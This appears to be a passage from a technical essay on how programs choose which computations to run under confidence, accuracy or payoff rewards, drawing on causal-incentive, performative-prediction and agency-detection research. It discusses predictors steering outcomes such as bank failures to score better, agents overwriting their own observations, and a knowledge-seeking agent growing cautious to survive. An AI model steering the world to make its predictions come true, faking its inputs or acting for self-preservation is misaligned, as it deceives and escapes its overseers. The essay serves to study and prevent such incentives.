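Philosophers arrived at the same pair of readings by asking why anyone should gather evidence. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that, for someone who maximizes expected utility, looking at free evidence before deciding is never worse in expectation than deciding at once, and is strictly better if some possible result would improve the decision. This is because one can always ignore the evidence and choose the option that looks best now, which has the same expected utility as deciding at once. Picking the best option after each possible result is at least as good in every case, so it is at least as good on average.

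The average belief after a result equals the belief before it. Because each curve is convex, its average height over the possible beliefs after the result is never below its height at the belief before it. The two heights are equal when the possible beliefs all lie on one straight stretch of the curve, which is why the second simulation in the example gains nothing by itself.

In Good's argument, evidence is valuable for its effect on decisions. The philosopher Graham Oddie published a version in 1997 in which the value lies in the beliefs themselves. If the measure of accuracy gives a believer the highest expected score for holding the beliefs that the evidence supports, then expected accuracy is a convex function of belief, and the same inequality follows. With a strictly curved measure such as the logarithmic score, any result that could change the belief has positive value, even if no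 practical choice depends on it. The gambler who splits a bet also gains from every such result, so this property is not unique to purely intellectual curiosity.

Neither version determines when to stop gathering evidence once gathering it uses resources. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, a philosophy manuscript, takes up the related question of which norms govern inquiry. It calls these norms zetetic, following Jane Friedman, and cites David Thorstad as a defender of the view that they are just the norms that apply to any other action. Against this view, the manuscript argues that an experiment can be good as inquiry and morally wrong, as when researchers starve octopuses to learn something of no practical use. It adds that inquiry is hard to pick out as a type of action because almost everything people do gives them evidence. For example, eating tacos shows that the salsa hasn't gone bad.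 If inquiry has norms of its own, they must therefore come from a distinct way of evaluating actions.

The manuscript also rejects the natural proposal that inquiry aims at accurate beliefs. Imagine a biologist studying an isolated miniature ecosystem whose future is hard to predict. Burning it to ash would make the biologist's beliefs about its future far more accurate than watching it would, but nobody thinks good inquiry requires this. The manuscript explains this by saying that inquiry aims to discover truths, not to create them. One might object that ash is physically complicated and so hard to describe accurately. The manuscript replies that the example can be changed so that the ecosystem is turned into diamond instead.

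The example is a persuasive objection to accuracy as a complete account of inquiry, but it relies on the biologist's ability to change the fact in question. The manuscript considers excluding such cases by counting only accuracy about matters that the inquirer's available actions cannot affect. The hidden bit W already meets this restriction because no simulation changes it, so an accuracy reward can favour only discovering its value.

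The optimal metalevel policy subtracts a penalty of 0.05 for computing from a probability of being right, and this penalty can be read as practical or epistemic. It could represent electricity, which a purely epistemic norm apparently has no way to weigh against accuracy. But if the program has other questions to answer, time spent on W is taken from them, and 0.05 could be the expected loss of accuracy on those questions. Someone who considers inquiry practical and someone who considers it epistemic can therefore endorse the same stopping rule for different reasons.

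### Where the rewards come apart

The equivalence with payoff requires a convex reward. Suppose a designer wants tentative answers and gives a reward of 1 for a final belief of 0.8 in either value, and nothing for any other belief. After one simulation, the program's belief is 0.8. A second simulation will then run for free unless the program gives up 0.05 of reward to cancel it. The second result would move the belief to 0.5 or 0.941, and the program might not be able to get back to 0.8, so it should cancel. By Good's theorem, no calibrated program with a convex reward would gain by giving up reward to avoid free evidence. A decision problem in which the program picks the best available act cannot produce such avoidance. Araya-López and colleagues consider only convex rewards because a reward meant to reduce uncertainty should be high near certainty and low in the middle.

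Without convexity, the reward can still be read as a measure of accuracy, but only in a weak sense. There is always a score that depends on the belief and on W and has the required average. It will not be a score under which the program does best by reporting its true beliefs, because those scores always have convex averages.

The other requirement is calibration. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, point out that David Blackwell's classic theorem on the value of information also assumes that decision makers know how the evidence is generated. Suppose the simulations are 60% reliable but the program treats them as 80% reliable. When two agree, its belief is 0.941, but the true probability is 0.69. This mistake does no harm under a right-or-wrong payoff, because the program makes the same pick either way. The gambler, however, stakes 94% on the more likely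 value and loses an average of 0.32 doublings, while the confidence reward 1 − H(b) records a gain of 0.68.

Whether miscalibration changes the policy depends on how the policy is chosen. A program that plans with its own mistaken model calculates the same expected value for all three rewards, so it runs the same computations under each. The rewards can lead to different policies if a training process tries out policies and keeps the one that actually earns the most. For example, the simulations might be no better than coin tosses while the program still treats them as 80% reliable. Under the accuracy or payoff version, training would favour running none, because every pick is right half the time and each simulation brings a deduction from the reward. Under the confidence version, where the reward is again max(b, 1 − b), training would favour running exactly one, because any result would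 move the belief to 0.8 and earn 0.75 after the deduction, even though the simulation carried no information about W.

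## What the computations can change

The program's choices don't show which of the three rewards it is maximizing, but someone who knows the reward can use the causal influence test to check which variables each choice affects and whether the reward depends on those variables.

### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) discusses a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. Suppose the user sees the post the system actually chose, but has the opinions that a different post would have produced. If this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions.

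Let U be the total reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward when a variable X takes the value it would have had under decision d while everything else follows the actual decision. There is a control incentive on X when E[U(X_d)] differs from E[U] for some d. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Whether the incentive exists when there is such a path depends on the probabilities and rewards. For example, if both options gave a reward of 1 whatever W was, the path through the act would still exist, but the choice of act would make no difference to the reward. There is no control incentive on a side effect that doesn't influence the reward, even if every optimal policy produces it.

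The definition covers only one decision, but the program makes several. A known workaround is to fix the later decisions at their optimal rules and treat the first as the only decision. In the three-computation example, that decision is whether to run the first computation, and the alternative d is to stop at once. The optimal policy's value is 0.896 − 0.116 = 0.78, where 0.116 is the average deduction for computing. Now suppose the program runs its computations as usual, with the same deduction, but ends with the belief it would have had by stopping at once, which is 0.5. Its expected reward falls to 0.5 − 0.116 = 0.384. The same calculation for the other variables gives this table, in which any value other than 0.78 indicates a control incentive.

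| Variable given the value it would have had without computing | Confidence reward | Accuracy reward | Payoff reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Act A | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.384 |
| Outcome X | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.384 |
| Hidden fact W | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

All three rewards give the program an incentive to control its own belief, but only the payoff reward also gives it an incentive to control the act and the outcome. None gives it an incentive to control W, because no arrow leads from a computation to W. The program therefore cannot control the part of the world that the accuracy reward depends on.

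A program could still benefit from controlling W if it had the power to. Everitt and colleagues call this *value of control*, and it requires only a path from the variable to utility. If a program with an accuracy or payoff reward could fix W at 1 and choose its policy accordingly, it would answer "1" immediately and receive 1 instead of 0.78. Under the confidence reward, it would gain nothing from fixing W in the example. Two simulations agree 68% of the time whichever value W has, so a program that formed its beliefs in the same way would be no more confident. The accuracy and confidence rewards therefore differ in whether the program would benefit from controlling W, even though they give the same incentives in the table.

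*Intention* is a stronger notion than a control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, but still requires a directed path from the decision through the intended outcome to utility, so the program cannot intend to change W under any of the three rewards. Similarly, MEG is zero for a goal about something the policy cannot influence.

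These verdicts depend on how accurate the diagram is. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires knowing the causal relationships and can't compare the strengths of different incentives. A real machine may also have connections to the world that the example leaves out.

### The final act

Most programs compute something in order to act on it. If an act depends on the final belief, the computations have causal descendants outside the machine, whatever the reward is. There is a control incentive only if the reward also depends on the act's effects.

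Designers can sometimes remove that dependence. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the post-selection system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but this would not increase the system's reward. The system would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it would offer posts the user likes. The model must predict what the original user would click on, excluding the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself.

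Scoring a program against W works in a similar way, provided that the program's act can't affect W. This fails if the program acts first and is scored against W as it later turns out. For example, a program that predicts whether a machine will run tomorrow, and can also switch it off, can predict that the machine won't run and then switch it off. The biologist who burns an ecosystem to make it predictable does the same kind of thing. Rewarding accuracy then gives the program an incentive to control W, and therefore to run any computation that shows how.

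### Reports that people act on

A program's report can change the world even if the program can do nothing else. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a prediction concerns people. Sometimes influence is the purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness in time to prevent it. The paper distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence the environment. But if a prediction affects its own score, the need for accuracy can create an incentive to influence the environment.

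A variation on the three-computation example shows how. Let W be whether a bank would fail if nobody said anything, and Y whether it fails after the program's report. A report that the bank will survive has no effect, but a report that it will fail makes customers withdraw their money, which causes half of the banks that would have survived to fail. The program earns 1 if its report matches Y, and its simulations have the same reliability and cost as before.

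Backward induction gives a policy that checks predictions of failure less carefully than predictions of survival, because a mistaken prediction of failure still has a 50% chance of coming true. The program runs one simulation, and if the result points to failure, it stops and reports failure. If the result points to survival, it runs a second simulation, and a third if the first two disagree. This policy is worth 0.823, compared with 0.806 for the original policy, which treats the two answers alike.

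Half of the banks would have failed without any reports, compared with 52.6% under the original policy and 55.8% under the new one. The reward doesn't favour failure, and both policies report the answer that most of their simulations support, so the extra failures come entirely from the choice of computations. The diagram now has a path from the choice to compute, through the belief, the report and Y, to utility. A program rewarded only for accuracy therefore has an incentive to control what happens to the bank.

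The verdict changes only if the report reaches people who can still affect the outcome and the score uses the outcome they produce. The process that chooses the policy must also take the report's effect on the outcome into account. If it doesn't, the program keeps the original policy and still causes some banks to fail, but only as a side effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two mechanisms, learning and steering. They also review *performative power*, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A diagram alone can't show how strong that influence is.

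Many real systems are retrained repeatedly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as two alternating steps, in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then changes the data. Each new model therefore fits a world that the last one helped to produce. This process can settle at what Perdomo and colleagues call *performative stability*, where the predictions are calibrated for the outcomes that follow from acting on them. They give conditions under which retraining does so with nearly the smallest possible error. A retrained model can therefore change the world a great deal even though nobody selected it for doing so.

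Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a prediction a *fixed point* if the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. They show that for yes-or-no questions where a prediction has bounded influence, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes. They prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations of a simple case, the prediction error was often larger than 5–10%.

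### Time, energy and a network that paces

Computing uses resources, which are also part of the world. If the charge of 0.05 stands for electricity, the amount of electricity used lies on a path to utility from the choice to compute. Setting that amount to zero without changing the computations would raise each of the three expected rewards from 0.78 to 0.896. So even the confidence reward gives an incentive to control something outside the program.

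In the example, this incentive only makes the program compute less. It would have other effects if the program could also lower the cost of computing or obtain more computation. Eliminating the cost would be worth up to 0.116 per run, and removing the limit of three computations would be worth 0.014, again under every reward. Even a program rewarded only for confidence would gain from an act that achieved either at a cost below its value. The metalevel decision process contains no such act, because it takes the cost and the limit as given. Laurent Orseau, an AI theorist, made a related point in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He noted that the usual model of an agent puts the process that chooses its actions outside the environment, whereas a real program runs on a computer that is part of the environment.

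Computing also takes time, during which the world can change. Under a payoff reward, a delay matters if it changes what the act achieves, for example because an opportunity has passed. Under an accuracy reward, a delay matters if it changes what the program can learn or which fact it has to report. For example, a program asked whether it is raining could wait until the answer was obvious.

Training can even produce external actions that serve to gain time for computing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained on a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The reward was −0.1 for every step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off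 and 10 for finishing the level. The network carries an internal state from one step to the next and does a fixed amount of computation at each step. It could not stand still, so the only way to get more computation before a risky push was to make other moves first.

On some levels, the network walks in a loop back to its starting position without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on levels of medium difficulty, most of them starting within the first five steps. The loops do nothing to solve the puzzle, and each step incurs a penalty.

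Several experiments indicate that the loops give the network time to compute. The researchers trained a simple model to read the network's planned box movements from its internal state, then compared steps inside loops with steps at the same point in other games. On hard levels, the plans at the start of a loop matched the later moves with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy up to 100%) of 51%, compared with 68% in the other games. The plans then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 in the other games. Freezing the game for six steps at the start while the network kept computing removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced individual loops with equally long freezes, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

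To test whether training favours this behaviour, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an added option to stand still. The penalty for moving remained 0.1 per step, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1 in different versions. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the network did so instead of walking in loops. The total number of steps spent standing still or looping stayed roughly constant, and the networks solved between 60% and 70% of levels. This is good evidence that most of the loops occur because of the computation they allow, although Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small fraction may be accidental.

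The rewards explain why training would keep such a habit. Ignoring any discount for delay, a loop of six steps reduces the total reward by 0.6, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing the level by more than 6 percentage points. A smaller increase is enough if failure would leave the network in an unsolvable level, penalized at every step until time runs out. Six frozen steps at the start of each level raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels, so looping is most worthwhile when the network does it selectively.

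For this network, choosing to think longer means choosing to move, so its position on the board is a descendant of that choice. The network returns to its original position with a better plan, which changes its later pushes. Its reward comes from boxes, so the experiment shows the effect of a payoff reward and doesn't show that a reward for belief would have the same effect. A reward for belief could do so in principle, if moving were still the only way to get more calculation. Sokoban is also a forgiving test, because nothing else on the board moves while the network paces.

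### When a computation is an experiment

A simulation gives information about W without changing it, but an experiment may have to change what it measures, as when someone strikes a match to find out whether it will light. Some steps that programs take while working out an answer are closer to experiments. A database query usually changes little, while a question sent to a person may prompt them to act. The verdict for a confidence or accuracy reward changes if the step affects something outside the program and the information it returns depends on that effect.

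Knowledge-seeking agents are the extreme case of this. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* defines an agent with no external reward whose goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes one version, which gives a prior weight to every computer program that could be generating its observations. Each observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else. The agent's utility is minus the total weight of the remaining programs, measured a fixed number of steps ahead.

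For example, suppose the agent faces a machine with a button and has four equally likely hypotheses about it. Under two of them, pressing the button turns on a red lamp, and under the other two, a green one. Pressing it rules out two hypotheses and leaves half of the total weight, whereas doing nothing leaves all of it, so the agent presses the button. Its utility depends only on its observations and prior weights, so this is in substance a confidence reward, yet it leads the agent to act in the world. The button's other effects matter to the agent only if they change what it can still learn.

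Ring and Orseau compared this knowledge-seeking agent with others in a world containing a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward, and that an agent whose goal is to predict its next observation would use it to make its observations predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. These are informal arguments about ideal agents that no computer could run exactly, but they do show that two goals about an agent's own knowledge can lead to opposite behaviour, with the predictor avoiding new information about the world and the knowledge-seeker looking for it. If the environment can also alter the agent's code, Ring and Orseau expect the knowledge-seeker to become somewhat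 more cautious, since its survival now affects how much it can learn.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that for such an agent exploring is the same as pursuing its goal, and that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked by manipulating the environment. The early version worked only in deterministic worlds. Elsewhere it could get stuck watching random noise, such as television static. A variant described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) shows why. Its utility is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to its observations, so each toss of a fair coin adds one bit (using base-2 logarithms), even if the agent already knows that the coin is fair and learns nothing from the toss. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, by Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, defines an agent that does not treat noise as information. The paper shows that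 this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape from.

The program in the three-computation example would have much the same aim under the entropy reward, 1 − H(b). It acts only inside the machine because it can only run simulations. If it could also press buttons, the same reward would favour pressing them whenever that was the most efficient way to learn about W.

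### Training that leaves out consequences

Bengio and colleagues address the worry that an accurate predictor would learn to influence what it predicts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they require *consequence-invariant training*. No part of training, including the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, may favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The predictor learns from a fixed set of past records, and its target is the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for those records. It may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

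Training would score the bank predictor on records of earlier banks. The predictor could learn from these records that reports of failure cause failures. But its score would not depend on what happened to a bank after the predictor's own report, so the score would never reflect the gain from 0.806 to 0.823 that comes from exploiting this effect.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. Some relabellings of possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses, leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant objective gives a predictor the same score before and after any such relabelling. An objective that rewarded one particular future would lack this symmetry, because a relabelling could turn that future into another. They prove that the exact Bayesian answer has the symmetry.

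An example from Bengio and colleagues shows what the symmetry rules out. A number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will go up, that becomes the actual probability. All predictions in that range are therefore equally accurate, and a predictor could steer the number toward 10 by publishing 3/4 whenever it was below 10. But up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that publishes 3/4 at position 5 must publish 1/4 at position −5, which makes the number more likely to move away from 10. It therefore can't steer toward 10 from every starting point, but it can still steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap and say that the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyze.

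Something must still choose which of several self-fulfilling predictions to publish. In the proposed design, a *scaffold* does this. It is ordinary code around the predictor that follows explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the prediction with the lowest estimated risk of harm. The steering then happens in code that people can inspect, but the system as a whole can still have a control incentive on the world.

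The safety argument also needs assumptions about imperfect predictors, because training never reaches the exact Bayesian answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold, even after a guardrail withholds those that look risky. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small enough, but neither can be calculated directly in practice. The argument also assumes that the exact Bayesian answer is safe enough behind the guardrail, and that nobody chose the prior or the data in order to steer the world.

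To show why R might be tiny, they imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users, each through 100 errors by the guardrail. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together. For instance, one mistaken belief about a drug could affect every conversation about it.

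The argument does not cover misuse, interactions between several predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing. It also covers only a single training run. Developers may add the observed effects of one predictor's answers to the records used to train the next. Even if each run follows the rule, the sequence of runs could change the world as repeated retraining does.

Choosing computations raises a further difficulty when the options include outside tools. Bengio and colleagues would allow tool use only to reduce the error on the current question. They say that success for any learned component that chooses tool calls should mean improving the predictor's training objective. Like Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, such a component would be rewarded for improving beliefs, while some of its actions could affect the world. If it could get a better answer by asking a laboratory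 to run an experiment, this definition of success would favour asking, regardless of the experiment's other effects. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of agents with tools to later work.

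## Whether the policy adapts when mechanisms change

The adaptation test can begin without a known reward, whereas the causal influence test starts from one and traces what each choice can affect. An experimenter changes how some part of the world works, informs whoever or whatever chooses the policy, and checks whether the policy changes. If a program stops running simulations once its picks no longer matter, it was probably running them to help it pick.

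### Mechanisms and terminal edges

By the definition of Kenton and colleagues, a firm is an agent and a rock is not, because only the firm would adapt. The firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The test for this gives each variable in a causal diagram a partner, its *mechanism variable*, which is the rule for how the variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision, this rule is the policy. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first rule changes the second. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of a man who waters his lawn. If someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water, he will water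 it less. Such a change is a *pre-policy intervention*, because it happens early enough for the policy to take it into account. A *post-policy intervention* happens too late for that. When there are repeated rounds, a pre-policy intervention lasts for every round, and the experimenter looks at the policy after any learning has settled.

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has only a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right. It would learn to go left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice sent it to the wrong side more than half the time. The policy therefore responds to changes in both the cheese's location and the ice, but the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

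The experimenter can show this with a *structural mechanism intervention*, which makes a variable ignore its direct causes, for example by fixing its value or drawing it at random. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is. In general, an arrow from the mechanism of a variable Y to the policy for a decision D is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

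1. The policy still responds to changes in Y's mechanism when everything that Y directly affects ignores Y. This rules out variables that matter only as a means to something else.
2. The policy stops responding to those changes when everything that D directly affects ignores D. This rules out policies that change for some reason other than the decision's consequences.

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by changing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. They label a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. For the mouse, this correctly identifies the choice of direction as the decision and getting the cheese as the utility.

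### How the best policy changes with the stakes

Suppose a right pick in the three-computation example has a utility of s instead of 1. The first computation raises the chance of a right pick from 0.5 to 0.8 but reduces utility by 0.05, so it is worth running if 0.3 × s is more than 0.05, or s is above 1/6. Running a second computation, and a third if the first two disagree, raises the chance by a further 0.096 but reduces utility by another 0.066 on average, so it is worthwhile if s is above 0.066/0.096 = 0.6875.

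The optimal policy therefore runs no computations when s is below 1/6, one when s is between 1/6 and 0.6875, and two or three when s is higher. There are no other thresholds, because a third result can't change the pick once two agree. An experimenter who raised the payoff from 1 to 100 would see no change in the policy and might wrongly conclude that the payoff doesn't affect the program. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues require an intervention large enough to change the optimal policy.

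The policy also responds to the reliability of the computations. At a reliability of 0.5 the results are no better than coin tosses, so the best policy stops at once. For a reliability r above 0.5 and a payoff of 1, the first computation adds r − 0.5 to the chance of a right pick. Continuing to a second and possibly a third adds r(1 − r)(2r − 1), at an average cost of 0.05 × (1 + 2r(1 − r)). The best policy runs no computations up to a reliability of 0.55, one up to about 0.66, and two or three up to about 0.93. Above that it runs only one again, because checking a result that reliable adds less than it costs.

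### Which edges are terminal

To apply the labels, we need a diagram of the example. The policy consists of several choices, but we can treat the whole rule for computing and stopping as one decision, D, made in advance. D and the hidden fact W have arrows to the record of results. The record has arrows to the final belief and to the total cost, which depends on the number of results. The belief has an arrow to the act A, and A and W have arrows to the outcome X, here the payoff received. The diagram has no node for the total score.

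The table gives an example of a change to each mechanism under the payoff reward, with all the other mechanisms held fixed. (The row for W supposes that the program picks "1" when its belief is 0.5.)

| Mechanism | Example of a change | New best policy | Edge to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | a right pick pays 0.5 | run one computation | terminal |
| Cost | each computation costs 0.10 | run one computation | terminal |
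| Results | reliability falls to 0.5 | run none | not terminal |
| Belief update | belief stays at 0.5 whatever the results | run none | not terminal |
| Act A | the program picks at random | run none | not terminal |
| Prior on W | W is 1 in 95% of cases | run none | not terminal |

The outcome and the cost affect nothing else in the diagram, so they have no other effects to cut, and the policy responds to them directly. It stops responding if the record of results no longer depends on D, because D can then change neither the payoff nor the cost. The edges from the outcome and the cost to the policy are therefore both terminal.

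The best policy stops responding to changes in the belief update once the act no longer depends on the belief. If the program will pick "1" whatever it believes, computing is a waste under any update rule. Similarly, once neither the results nor the outcome depends on W, the prior on W makes no difference to the best policy. So under a payoff reward, the test treats the program's beliefs the way it treats the mouse's position, as something useful for getting something else.

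These labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. Someone who includes all three variables will label the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings a utility. Someone who leaves out the third will find that the designer's goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. Similarly, if we added a node for the total score to the diagram of our example, only that node would have a terminal edge.

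Leaving out variables has a more serious effect here. If the diagram omits both the act and the outcome, the final belief affects nothing else in it. The policy still responds to changes in the update rule, so the belief is labelled a utility. This happens under all three rewards, including the payoff reward, so an experimenter who looks only inside the machine will always conclude that the program computes for the sake of its beliefs.

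The test also cannot label W a utility, because no directed path leads from the computations to W. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a terminal edge requires such a path from the decision to the utility. Under an accuracy reward, the terminal edges come from the cost and from the score, which compares the report with W. If the experimenter leaves the score out, the test labels the final belief a utility instead. The labels alone are therefore a poor guide to whether an accuracy goal is about the world, and the changes the policy responds to are more informative.

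### Two changes that separate the rewards

The confidence, accuracy and payoff rewards give the same policy in the original example, but they may give different policies after a mechanism changes. Two changes are enough to distinguish the three rewards. In each case, the policy-chooser knows about the change, but the program still updates its belief from results by the original rule.

One change makes the results unrelated to W. Computing is then worthless under an accuracy or payoff reward but still worthwhile under a confidence reward, as with the miscalibrated program considered earlier.

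Under a confidence reward, how much the best policy computes depends on what replaces the old results. If the new results agree with one another as often as the old ones did, for instance because the simulations track some other hidden bit, nothing that matters to the reward has changed, and the best policy still runs two or three simulations. If the results become independent coin tosses, the first two agree only 50% of the time instead of 68%. After one result, continuing is then worth 0.5 × 0.941 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.796, slightly less than the 0.8 for stopping, so the best policy runs one simulation.

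The other change, described in the introduction, sets the payoff to 1 whatever the program picks, so the act no longer affects the outcome. Only the payoff reward then favours stopping at once. The accuracy and confidence rewards do not depend on the outcome, so their policies stay the same.

| Reward | Original example | Results unrelated to W, but agreeing as often as before | Results replaced by coin tosses | Outcome no longer depends on the act |
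|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | two or three | two or three | one | two or three |
| Accuracy | two or three | none | none | two or three |
| Payoff | two or three | none | none | none |

Only the payoff reward produces a policy that responds to what the act does in the world. The accuracy reward produces one that responds to whether the machine's results carry information about the world. Under a confidence reward, the policy responds only to how the program's own results and beliefs behave. All three policies satisfy Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, provided that something chooses the policy again when the mechanisms change, because their test treats a belief inside the machine like any variable outside it. The test therefore counts a system as an agent even if its only goal is its own certainty.

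The comparison requires holding the belief update fixed. If someone also recalibrated the program after the simulations became useless, the results would no longer change its beliefs, and the best policy would run no computations under any of the three rewards. Seeing a program stop when its simulations become useless is therefore weak evidence that its goal is to be right, unless the experimenter knows that its beliefs would have changed if it had continued.

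Kenton and colleagues describe a similar complication in the previous section's proposal to reward a recommender system for predicted instead of actual clicks. If developers train the click-predicting model on past user data, a change in how users react to posts changes the predictions, and so changes the system's policy. The usual diagram has no arrow for this, because the influence runs from one mechanism to another. They conclude that an incentive analysis based on such diagrams is reliable only when no mechanism except a policy depends on another mechanism. Regular recalibration also breaks this rule. If a program is rewarded for confidence but its developers keep checking its beliefs against W, it will in the long run respond to useless simulations as if it were rewarded for accuracy.

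The difference between the two rewards also depends on the cost of computing. If computations had no cost, a payoff-rewarded program whose act had no effect would earn the same reward whether or not it ran them. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always breaks ties in the same way, so that its policy doesn't change without a reason. If computations had no cost and the tie-breaking rule favoured computing, the payoff reward would be indistinguishable from the accuracy reward in the last column.

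### What the test takes for granted

The proof that the procedure labels every variable correctly also assumes that agents choose optimally after every intervention, and that experimenters can make a variable depend on its causes in any way. The connections between decisions and utilities must also fall into separate groups, one for each agent. If a human and a robot share the same utility, for instance, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

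A program with limited computing power may not be able to follow an optimal policy, but the test often works on suboptimal policies too. The myopic policy, which looks only one computation ahead, starts to compute when the payoff rises above 1/6, just as the optimal policy does. It doesn't respond when the payoff rises above 0.6875, because it never runs a second computation. The experimenter would still identify the payoff as a utility, but would need to change the payoff by more to do so.

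A program made of several parts can be harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a *critic* predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the reward the critic predicts for its action. Someone who models only the critic as an agent may conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, although the two parts together are. If a diagram treats them as a single unit, that unit's utility is the reward itself.

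A program that runs simulations could be built in the same way. One part might choose simulations to predict the options' payoffs accurately, while another picks the option with the highest predicted payoff. The first part would have only an accuracy goal, but the whole program would probably have a payoff goal. Examining the component that decides what to compute may therefore not be enough to show that a system is harmless.

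### A fixed policy adapts to nothing

So far, "the best policy changes" has meant that a different policy becomes the best one. This doesn't mean that any program changes. The optimal policy for the original example is a short table. If the simulation results become as random as coin tosses, a program that follows this table will still run 2.5 simulations on average. It will be right half the time and score 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, when it could have scored 0.5 by guessing without running any.

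Such a program isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say the same about a thermostat, which would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, and about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process, or the policy together with its training, as an agent. They consider it an important insight that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that creates it.

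Including the creation process solves the problem, but the definition doesn't determine how much of it to include. Suppose a designer cares about payoff but trains the program on confidence, because the confidence reward varies less from run to run. Someone then removes the act's effect on the outcome. The training process will still produce a program that computes. If the designer hears of the change, they will switch the training off or choose another reward. So the policy and its training together have a confidence goal, but if the system also includes the designer, it has a payoff goal.

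Readers of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues raised related objections. One thought that people intuitively see an agent as a physical system, and that it is odd to call a system plus the history of its creation an agent. Another asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right or wrong answers. The reply was that the reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", since it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The same reply included the suggestion to call systems that are agentic in themselves "proper agents". Humans are an example, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

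This distinction seems the right one for programs that choose computations, because worries about goal-directed AI are mostly about what a system will do after it is released. If all the adaptation happened during design, the program will keep behaving the same way even when circumstances change. That may be wasteful or harmful, but it isn't pursuing the goal by new means.

### A solver that recomputes the policy

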